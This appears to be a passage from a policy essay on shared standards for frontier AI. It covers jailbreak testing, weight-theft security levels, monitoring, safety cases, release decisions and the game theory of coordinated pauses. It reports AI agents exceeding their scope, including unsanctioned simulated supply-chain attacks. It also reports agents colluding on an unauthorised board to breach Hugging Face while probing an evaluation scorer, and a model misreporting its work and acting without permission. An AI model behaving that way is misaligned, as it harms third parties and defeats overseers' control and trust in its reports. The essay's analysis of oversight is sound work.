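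On the same day, Nvidia released its own suite, Model Risk Bench. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, Nvidia built it with Microsoft and other members of an industry alliance, and it combines shared definitions of risk, evaluations, and further training to correct the weaknesses the evaluations reveal. Anyone can download it, which will help small developers that can't afford to write their own tests. But developers who train a model on a suite's evaluations can't use the same evaluations to show that the model is safe, so a common standard would need a separate version that is kept out of training.

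The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information. On that schedule it would probably have to adopt existing tests. It could first borrow a method from chemistry, in which laboratories analyse samples of the same material and compare results. Each company and one outside group would test the same older model, with the same written instructions, without seeing the others' results. If their scores differed by 20 points, the instructions would not be ready to use in deciding whether to release a model.

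## Judging safeguards and making the release decision

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough for what the model can now do. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that standards could set "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such a baseline needs separate measurements of safeguards against misuse, theft and models that exceed their scope.

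### Resistance to misuse

The most direct way to measure a safeguard is to ask experts to defeat it and record how long they take. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer almost any harmful request in a field. They found a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model in about ten minutes. They also found one in another model, released six months later, but it took them more than seven hours.

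Hours of effort are comparable between companies only if the testers have similar skill and start with the same information. Automation can also make the measure outdated. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, an attacker mainly needs computing power and access to the model, so a standard should count those as well as working hours.

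A second measurement is coverage, the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards stop. Companies usually have several layers of safeguards, and testing them all at once is often impractical. Suppose that in separate tests, a model answers 10% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both. If the filter misses only requests that the model also answers, 5% get through, ten times as many. A company that multiplies the two rates without checking for shared weaknesses may overstate its protection.

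How quickly a company repairs its safeguards also matters. If outsiders find a new universal jailbreak every month and the company closes each one in three days, attackers have a working jailbreak for about 36 days a year. If repairs take three weeks, they have one for about 252 days. A company that releases a model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous data before training was effective for open-weight protein models, but that users could undo the protection with further training.

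AISI has published a method for combining these measurements. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies why all this is enough. Three months later, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presented a worked example with a hypothetical developer. In it, testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get round the safeguards. The developer then combines that estimate with capability test results and assumptions about attackers in an "uplift model" to calculate how much real-world misuse the safeguards prevent.

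In the earlier hospital example, the safeguards had to deny the model's help to at least half of twenty groups of attackers. Testers might find that a typical group would need 60 hours to get round them. The safeguards meet the target if twelve groups would give up before then, but not if only eight would. Testers can establish the 60 hours reasonably well, but they have to guess how many groups would give up, because nobody has interviewed the attackers.

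AISI also recommends that developers monitor risk continuously after release, for example by repeating tests or paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk rises too far, developers strengthen the safeguards or change who has access.

### Protection against theft

The scale that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use for the security of model weights comes from RAND (2024) and has five levels.

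| Security level | Attackers the company can withstand |
|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs |
| **2** | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| **3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| **4** | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| **5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally assigned the defence against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use it. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so moving from level 3 to level 4 requires new kinds of defence.

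For a model that greatly accelerates AI research, Google DeepMind recommends RAND security level 3, which would protect the weights from criminals and disloyal employees. Anthropic recommends about level 4, which would also protect them from a foreign intelligence service's ordinary operations. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists security controls without naming a RAND level. The EU's Code asks companies to set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to level 3. The Code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since guarding the weaker model would achieve little.

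None of these texts recommends level 5 in every case, and few organisations could reach it soon. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for a data centre at that level.

A company's security level is harder to verify than its score on a test. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about what states could do. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that has never detected a theft could be well protected or could have missed one.

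RAND also warns that the feasibility of some attacks may change substantially. Its scores date from 2024, before AI agents could complete a whole attack on a practice network. A criminal group with such an agent may now be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from states, so a company that follows the 2024 checklist for level 3 may no longer withstand level 3 attackers. A standard should therefore define each level by its attackers and update the list of defences.

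### Staying within scope

Testers can measure whether a model stays within its authorised scope by giving it tasks that it could finish more easily by breaking a rule. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. These rates come from scenarios that AISI designed, so they don't measure how often customers' own sessions would go wrong. But if the two models faced the same scenarios, the difference is good evidence that the newer model was more likely to exceed its scope.

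Alignment tests estimate how often a model will misbehave, and monitoring can limit the damage when it does. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore act for about an hour after the system first detects a concern.

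A standard for monitors would need to limit missed violations and delay, and check that staff can handle the false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day, and its model commits a violation in one of every 10,000. A monitor that catches 95% of those 100 violations misses five a day. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take staff 500 hours a day, and tired staff may start to dismiss real alerts.

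Monitors also work less well when a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing. In early September, Pachocki acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned its board that human supervisors could become unable to understand such reasoning. OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information without following its procedures, but one of its research managers agreed with their recommendations on monitoring. A monitor that caught 95% of violations by one model might catch far fewer by the next, so companies would have to retest it with each new model.

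### A decision table

A shared standard could turn these measurements into a decision by grading safeguards by the people and systems they have been shown to withstand. In this illustrative table, High and Critical are two common capability thresholds and do not follow any one company's definitions.

| Capability | **Level 0:** no convincing evidence | **Level 1:** weights secure, model contained and monitored in staff use | **Level 2:** also safe with vetted, monitored customers | **Level 3:** also withstands determined attackers among the public |
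|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below High** | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| **High** | Hold | Internal use only | Restricted release | Release |
| **Critical** | Hold | Hold | Internal use only | Restricted release |

"Hold" means that nobody uses the model for practical work, though researchers may still study it in isolation. A company's level is that of its weakest protection. If its filters would withstand the public but a criminal group could steal the weights, the company is at level 0.

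At Critical, every outcome requires one more level of safeguards than at High. The extra level is a safety margin, like those in METR's template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), in case the evidence is mistaken. As a result, even a company with excellent safeguards could not release a Critical model to the public. To allow this, a standard-setter could add a fourth level of safeguards, but would first have to work out what evidence could justify it.

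### How a safety case supports a decision

A table only helps if the company puts its model in the right row and column. The company can argue for that placement in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers deployment in a given context. A case for giving a model to fifty banks' security teams therefore provides little support for giving it to everyone.

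According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a company can argue that its model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which places the model in the table's top row. For a more dangerous model, the company can argue that the safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm, and these arguments determine the column. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also begins with the argument that a model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, which is the simplest to make and the first to fail as models improve.

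For a restricted release to the fifty banks, the company might claim that thieves cannot take the weights, that every customer is who it says it is, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, and that the model will stay within its permissions. It would attach test results to each claim and describe the remaining risks. If the conclusion needs all four claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 81% (0.95⁴). If any one of four safeguards would be enough to prevent the harm, the chance of preventing it is much higher. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether all the claims must hold or whether they back each other up.

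On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment.

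OpenAI's documentation is meant to address alignment training, containment and monitoring. The company would track whether a model recognises tests and set levels of test recognition that would block further progress. It would also keep automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for holes in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that the senior reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must begin a plan for pausing every affected run.

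Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is assessing four claims that show what the argument about scope might look like. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the claims that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. If the last claim is false, the second and third become much weaker, because testers might have missed attempts that left no visible trace.

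In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi criticizes how OpenAI's guidelines define an incident, arguing that an attempt to break out should count even when a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Counting attempts would improve the safety case by showing that the model keeps trying. If a sandbox stops 99 attempts and misses one, a record of successful escapes contains only one event. thezvi also doubts that even the full list of measures would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

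### Three release decisions in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI published an independent evaluation that found continued improvement in exercises on breaking into practice systems and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Outsiders therefore had some evidence for treating the model as dangerous besides Anthropic's word.

A rival could have copied the decision but could not have derived a rule from Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold. Within weeks, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. If Anthropic and OpenAI had shared a threshold based on that simulation, both would have known in advance whether completing it required restricted access.

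Restricting a model may also give defenders only limited time. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model would have become available between August and November. Defenders would have had until then to use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses.

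OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after classifying it as Critical for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

In the illustrative table, a Critical model can get at most a restricted release. OpenAI's decision fits this rule if the standard applies only to the model's cyber functions, which OpenAI did restrict. It doesn't fit if the standard applies to the underlying model, because OpenAI gave the public access to a Critical model and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous abilities. A shared standard is safer if it applies to the underlying model, because a successful jailbreak could give the public some of those abilities.

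The public knew the definition of Critical and OpenAI's general reasons for its classification. A rival could have applied that definition and divided its own model's functions in the same way. But OpenAI's 2025 framework has no detailed standard for Critical safeguards, so the rival could not have used it to determine how hard the restrictions had to be to bypass. AISI's findings on out-of-scope attacks came out 25 days after the release began, so outside readers could not consider them beforehand.

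Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of internal test results. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

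OpenAI described the problems but gave no pass mark that a rival could use. Jain called the standard for releasing a model to users an "extremely high bar", according to RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026). Her public explanation compared the model with its predecessor. A rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the last would hold companies to different standards. A model that deceived users in 4% of tests would fail if its company's previous model had done so in 2%, while another company's model could pass at 15% if its predecessor had been at 20%. A common standard would need an absolute limit, perhaps alongside a requirement to explain any decline.

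OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Both commercial and safety reasons supported the decision, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. The case therefore provides little evidence about what OpenAI would do if customers loved a model that its safety team would not approve.

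### Whether public release is too late

The most serious known failure of 2026 happened before any public release decision. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR's independent investigation (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

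The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A standard that applied only from public release would not have required any safeguards during those nine days. One that applied from internal deployment might not have covered the attack either, because the agents were taking a test rather than working for staff.

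Outside testers face the same danger. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on a software supplier in that incident. Sending a model to a government institute for testing avoids the problem only if the institute has adequate containment.

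The first check should therefore come before a capable model gets tools in training or testing. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It keeps frontier training off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research environment. However, the risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document, applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases.

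On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) also published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the earlier stages of training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices advise developers to let agents connect only to approved addresses, to watch for ways of copying the weights, and to start or resume runs only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. "SI", for super intelligence, is the federal government's new term for AI. Companies could use the practices to start a common checklist, though the practices don't specify how much risk leaders should accept.

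The main objection to earlier gates is that they slow the research that makes models safer. Researchers have to run a highly capable model to find out whether a monitor can catch it misbehaving. OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. At that rate, a team with a fixed computing budget could run about 17% fewer monitored experiments. Small research groups outside the companies might find it hardest to pay for a sufficiently isolated environment.

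OpenAI reduced this drawback by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A common standard could adopt the same order, but it should not exempt safety research from containment, because the Hugging Face attack began in a test of dangerous abilities, which such an exemption would cover.

The objection is much stronger against a rule that developers must prove a model is aligned before they continue training or testing it, because they can get much of that evidence only by doing so. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and gives more weight to alignment as the model gets wider access. A shared standard could do the same by strictly requiring containment at the first gate and evidence of alignment at the later ones.

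## Why companies might not hold to a common threshold

Even if several companies agreed on the tests, the threshold and the safeguards, one of them could still release a model that the rules required it to hold back. Whether it does depends on what it would gain and what it expects the others to do.

### Holding or releasing

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model just over the common threshold. Each can release its model now or hold it until better safeguards are ready. The scores in this table are invented and reflect everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and harm to the public. A's score is listed first.

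| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B, so both release and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone would not help, because A would gain from releasing even if it were certain that B would keep its word.

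A penalty of 2 for releasing would change the decision. A company that released alone would get 2 instead of 4, and if both released, each would get nothing, so holding would be better in both cases. But the penalty also has to be likely enough. Without a penalty, releasing brings each company one point more than holding, so a penalty of 2 that is imposed only half the time cancels the gain. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4.

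Now suppose that customers distrust a company that releases alone, so it gets only 2.5. A would then rather hold if B holds, but release if B releases. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. If p is the chance that B holds, A can expect 3p + (1 − p) from holding and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from releasing. Holding is at least as good when p is two thirds or more, so the companies don't need a penalty if each is confident enough that the other will hold.

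The larger the group, the harder it is for each company to be confident that all the others will hold to the threshold. Six companies signed the White House Accord. If one release would spoil the arrangement for everyone, each company needs a two-thirds chance that all five others will hold. If it is 90% sure of each one separately, the chance that all five will hold is only 59% (0.9⁵). It would have to be about 92% sure of each to reach two-thirds.

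### What would make holding easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, the chance each company gives to the others cooperating. The other four concern the scores:

- **Shared upside:** the companies gain more when they all hold, perhaps because customers come to trust the whole industry.
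- **Low exposure:** a company that holds alone loses less, perhaps because some buyers prefer it.
- **Low advantage:** a company that releases alone gains less, perhaps because courts make it pay for the harm.
- **Shared downside:** the companies do worse when they all release, perhaps because an accident brings harsh regulation.

In the stag hunt, the trust a company needs in order to hold is y / (x + y), where x is how much better holding is than releasing if the rival holds (3 − 2.5, or 0.5), and y is how much worse it is if the rival releases (2 − 1, or 1). Changing any one of the four scores by half a point in favor of holding lowers the required trust from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no single half-point change would be enough, because releasing would still be better whatever the rival did.

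Drug companies also compete to reach the market first, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of a failure. They expected these forces to be weaker for AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is.

Companies also release models repeatedly, so breaking an agreement now can hurt a company in later rounds. Suppose that after one breach of the prisoner's dilemma agreement, both companies release in every later round. The company that broke the agreement gains one point now and loses one point in each round after that. It does better to keep the agreement if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, the company gains twice before it loses anything, and it must value each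 round at least about 71% as much as the one before. Quick detection therefore makes an agreement easier to keep.

Very fast progress could remove this protection. Askell and colleagues warn that such progress would make development more like a single round, since a company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear retaliation. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

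### Knowing how close the rivals are

A shared benchmark lets each company see where its rivals stand, and in one well-known model of an AI race, this knowledge makes disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

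If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because its project is now more dangerous if it wins. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1. More teams and more enmity therefore lower safety, while a larger μ raises it because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins.

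If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. It can afford s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap to the second team. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader takes only 20% of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
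|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for real companies, but the comparison between columns is relevant to shared testing. In the model, ignorance is always safest, and when enmity is low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.

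*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh that models two firms choosing how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold while sharing the danger of a disaster. In the model, the firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. However, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model cannot make agreements, so a leader can use knowledge of a rival's position only to judge how much safety it has to give up. Once companies can respond to one another over time, they can use the same knowledge to spot a breach. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. A standards body could try to expose breaches without encouraging leaders to give up safety, by telling members whether each company complies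 but keeping exact scores confidential. The public would then learn less about the models, and a company that held back a model would still reveal roughly how far it had got.

### Which game the companies are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks losing. That description fits a stag hunt as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were sure the others would slow down too.

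In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". This suggests that many of them would want their company to hold to a common threshold. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed. The statement says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. But people can sign a request for tools without promising to use them. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, even though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

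Whether companies hold to a common threshold probably depends on what it restricts. Few paying customers want help with a pathogen, so blocking such help loses a company few sales and gives little advantage to rivals that allow it. That resembles a stag hunt, in which each company would hold to the threshold if it expected the others to, or even a case where each would hold to it regardless. A limit on how fast models improve overall would cost far more in sales, and a company that broke it alone could take customers from all the others. Companies may therefore keep an agreement on biological safeguards while breaking one on the pace of training.

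A company's position in the race also affects whether it will hold to a common threshold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified game responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A company's board might behave differently, but the finding suggests that the company in second place needs watching at least as closely as the leader. It may support a threshold while the leader is waiting and it is catching up, then become less supportive when its own model reaches the same level.

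### Promises that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI promises to share information to show that they are more protective.

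A clause like this could discourage a breach, as the threat of retaliation does in the repeated game. It also protects a careful company from being the only one put at a disadvantage by its caution. But the least careful developer sets the level against which the others are measured. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90% of determined attackers and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that stop 50%. The company could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 55% and still be more protective than its rival. Another company could then use the clause to do the same.

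The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself. It also has to find out how good the rival's safeguards are, and the rival may publish little about them. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may change.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it narrowed its 2023 commitment to halt development and deployment if its tests showed that a model could cross certain risk thresholds. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, version 3.0 of the policy no longer requires a halt if a competitor has already released a similar system, or if Anthropic does not believe it leads its competitors. Anthropic cited the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation, and acknowledged that a rigid policy risked leaving it behind.

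The old promise was to hold even if the rival released, which in the invented scores meant accepting 1 instead of 2. The new promise is closer to what a sensible player would do in either game, but it would work badly as a common rule. If every company promised to pause only while it was ahead, at most one would be bound at any time. Two nearly level companies could each believe the other was leading, and then neither would pause.

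Customers can also punish a company for caution. When Anthropic changed its policy, it was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over revised terms for military use of Claude. The defence secretary had warned that Anthropic could lose its contracts if it refused them. That dispute concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance, but a company that expected similar treatment for holding back a model would need more assurance from its rivals that they would do the same.

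### Pausing alone

Companies sometimes stop without an agreement. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant for deployment and was keeping its largest planned frontier run on hold. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence of Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Anthropic later postponed its next pretraining run, also on its own.

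These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company never pauses unless forced to. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals did. Its agents had broken into another company, and it could expect lawsuits, political attention and the loss of customers if that happened again. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios.

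A company also gives up much less in a short pause than in a long one. Two weeks is a small part of a lead measured in months, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic held back a finished product while a competitor sold a similar one. Their conduct is decent evidence that companies will stop briefly to fix their own systems, but it is little evidence about whether one would hold back a profitable model for six months while others sold theirs.

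### A shared pause after one failed test

A coordinated pausing scheme is an agreement among frontier laboratories to halt some of their development, as Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains. The signal to stop could be a failed test at any member company. Such a scheme might work like this:

1. Each company tests its new models against the common threshold.
2. A model fails if it has crossed the threshold and its safeguards fall short of the required level.
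3. Its developer notifies the other members, describing the danger without explaining how to cause it.
4. All the members stop work on models with similar abilities. If the danger comes from customers, they stop releases. If it can arise in training, they stop that too.
5. The developer repairs its safeguards, and the others check whether their own models have the same weakness.
6. An agreed examiner repeats the test, and work resumes on the models that pass.

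The shared pause is meant to protect the company that reports a problem. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, and A's model fails a test because of a problem that takes three months to fix. If only A stops, it ends up two months behind. If B also has to stop when its own model reaches the same level, A loses much less by reporting the failure.

The members would also have to choose whether to resume together or separately. If everyone waits for the slowest repair, one struggling company can hold up the rest. If each company resumes when its own model passes, it has a reason to repair quickly, but also to rush. Resuming separately seems better if an outside examiner tests each model, since a company that rushed a poor repair would fail again.

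Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, has described similar requirements for a credible pause. Several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

A group of companies could rely on public pressure to stop a member from deploying a model after the member reports a failure. This needs no new institution, but a company that keeps its failure secret faces no pressure. *Tech companies join to make commitment to safety at AI Seoul Summit* (Chadwick, 2024) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomed the voluntary Seoul commitments but warned that "goodwill alone is not sufficient".

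The companies could instead sign a contract with penalties. That would come closest to the penalty of 2 in the invented game, but it might be illegal for competitors to agree to stop. Any company could also decline to sign, or leave when the contract expired.

Companies could hire one auditor to test all their models and announce when to pause. It would apply the same test everywhere and would not have to wait for a company to admit that its model had crossed the threshold. But an auditor that depends on the companies' fees may hesitate to pause them all at once, and a mistake in its method would affect every member.

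A government could also require the pause by law. The law would cover companies that never agreed to anything and could carry real penalties, but only within the government's reach. Developers might build several new models before legislators finish writing it. Political support in the United States is also uncertain. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's AI newsletter. But the Accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

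### Disputed results and weaker tests

False alarms would be expensive if one failed test stopped every company. Suppose six companies each test four new models a year, and the test wrongly fails 5% of safe models. Even if all 24 models are safe, the group would average 1.2 false alarms a year, with a 71% chance of at least one. Requiring a second, independent failure would cut that chance to about 6%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, only 81% of those models would fail both. As a compromise, a company could hold its own model after the first failure, and the shared pause would start only if the second test confirmed the result.

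A company that fails the test may also claim that the test was faulty, and sometimes it will be right, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro showed. Its rivals are poor judges of the claim because they gain by upholding the result if only the failing company has to stop, and by overturning it if everyone has to stop. An examiner from outside the group therefore has to review the claim by a deadline, and the model has to stay on hold until the examiner decides.

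Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company has broken an agreement, and that a company can fall short without intending to. If a standard allows restricted release to vetted customers, a company might vet 50 customers carefully or 5,000 quickly. A rival that treats the latter as a breach and releases its own model could turn a misunderstanding into a cycle of retaliation. A modest first response, such as a formal question with a short deadline, would lower that risk.

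A company can also reduce its chance of failing a test by testing less thoroughly. Suppose a thorough test finds a dangerous ability in 20% of new models and a quick one finds it in 5%. If each failure costs the company $500 million in delayed sales, thorough testing costs it an extra $75 million per model on average, before the cost of the test itself. A penalty for missed dangers could offset this, but if outsiders later discover only 30% of what the quick test missed, the penalty would have to be about $1.7 billion per discovery.

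Few companies would agree to a fine that large. If rivals pause too, a company that fails the test loses fewer customers to them while it waits. If an outside group runs the test, the company has little say in how hard to look for problems. Together, these two measures would probably do more to hold companies to the threshold than a large fine they expect to avoid.

### Developers outside the agreement

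The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their standards body on their own. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not leading that plan. A threshold adopted only by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not cover Meta and Nvidia, which have both published model weights, or developers in China and elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

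The same article warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If three developers each have a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous model and releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 14%, and with twenty developers it is about 64%. Most of the 72 programmes were probably far from the frontier, so the risk depends on how many developers can build a model over the threshold, and how soon.

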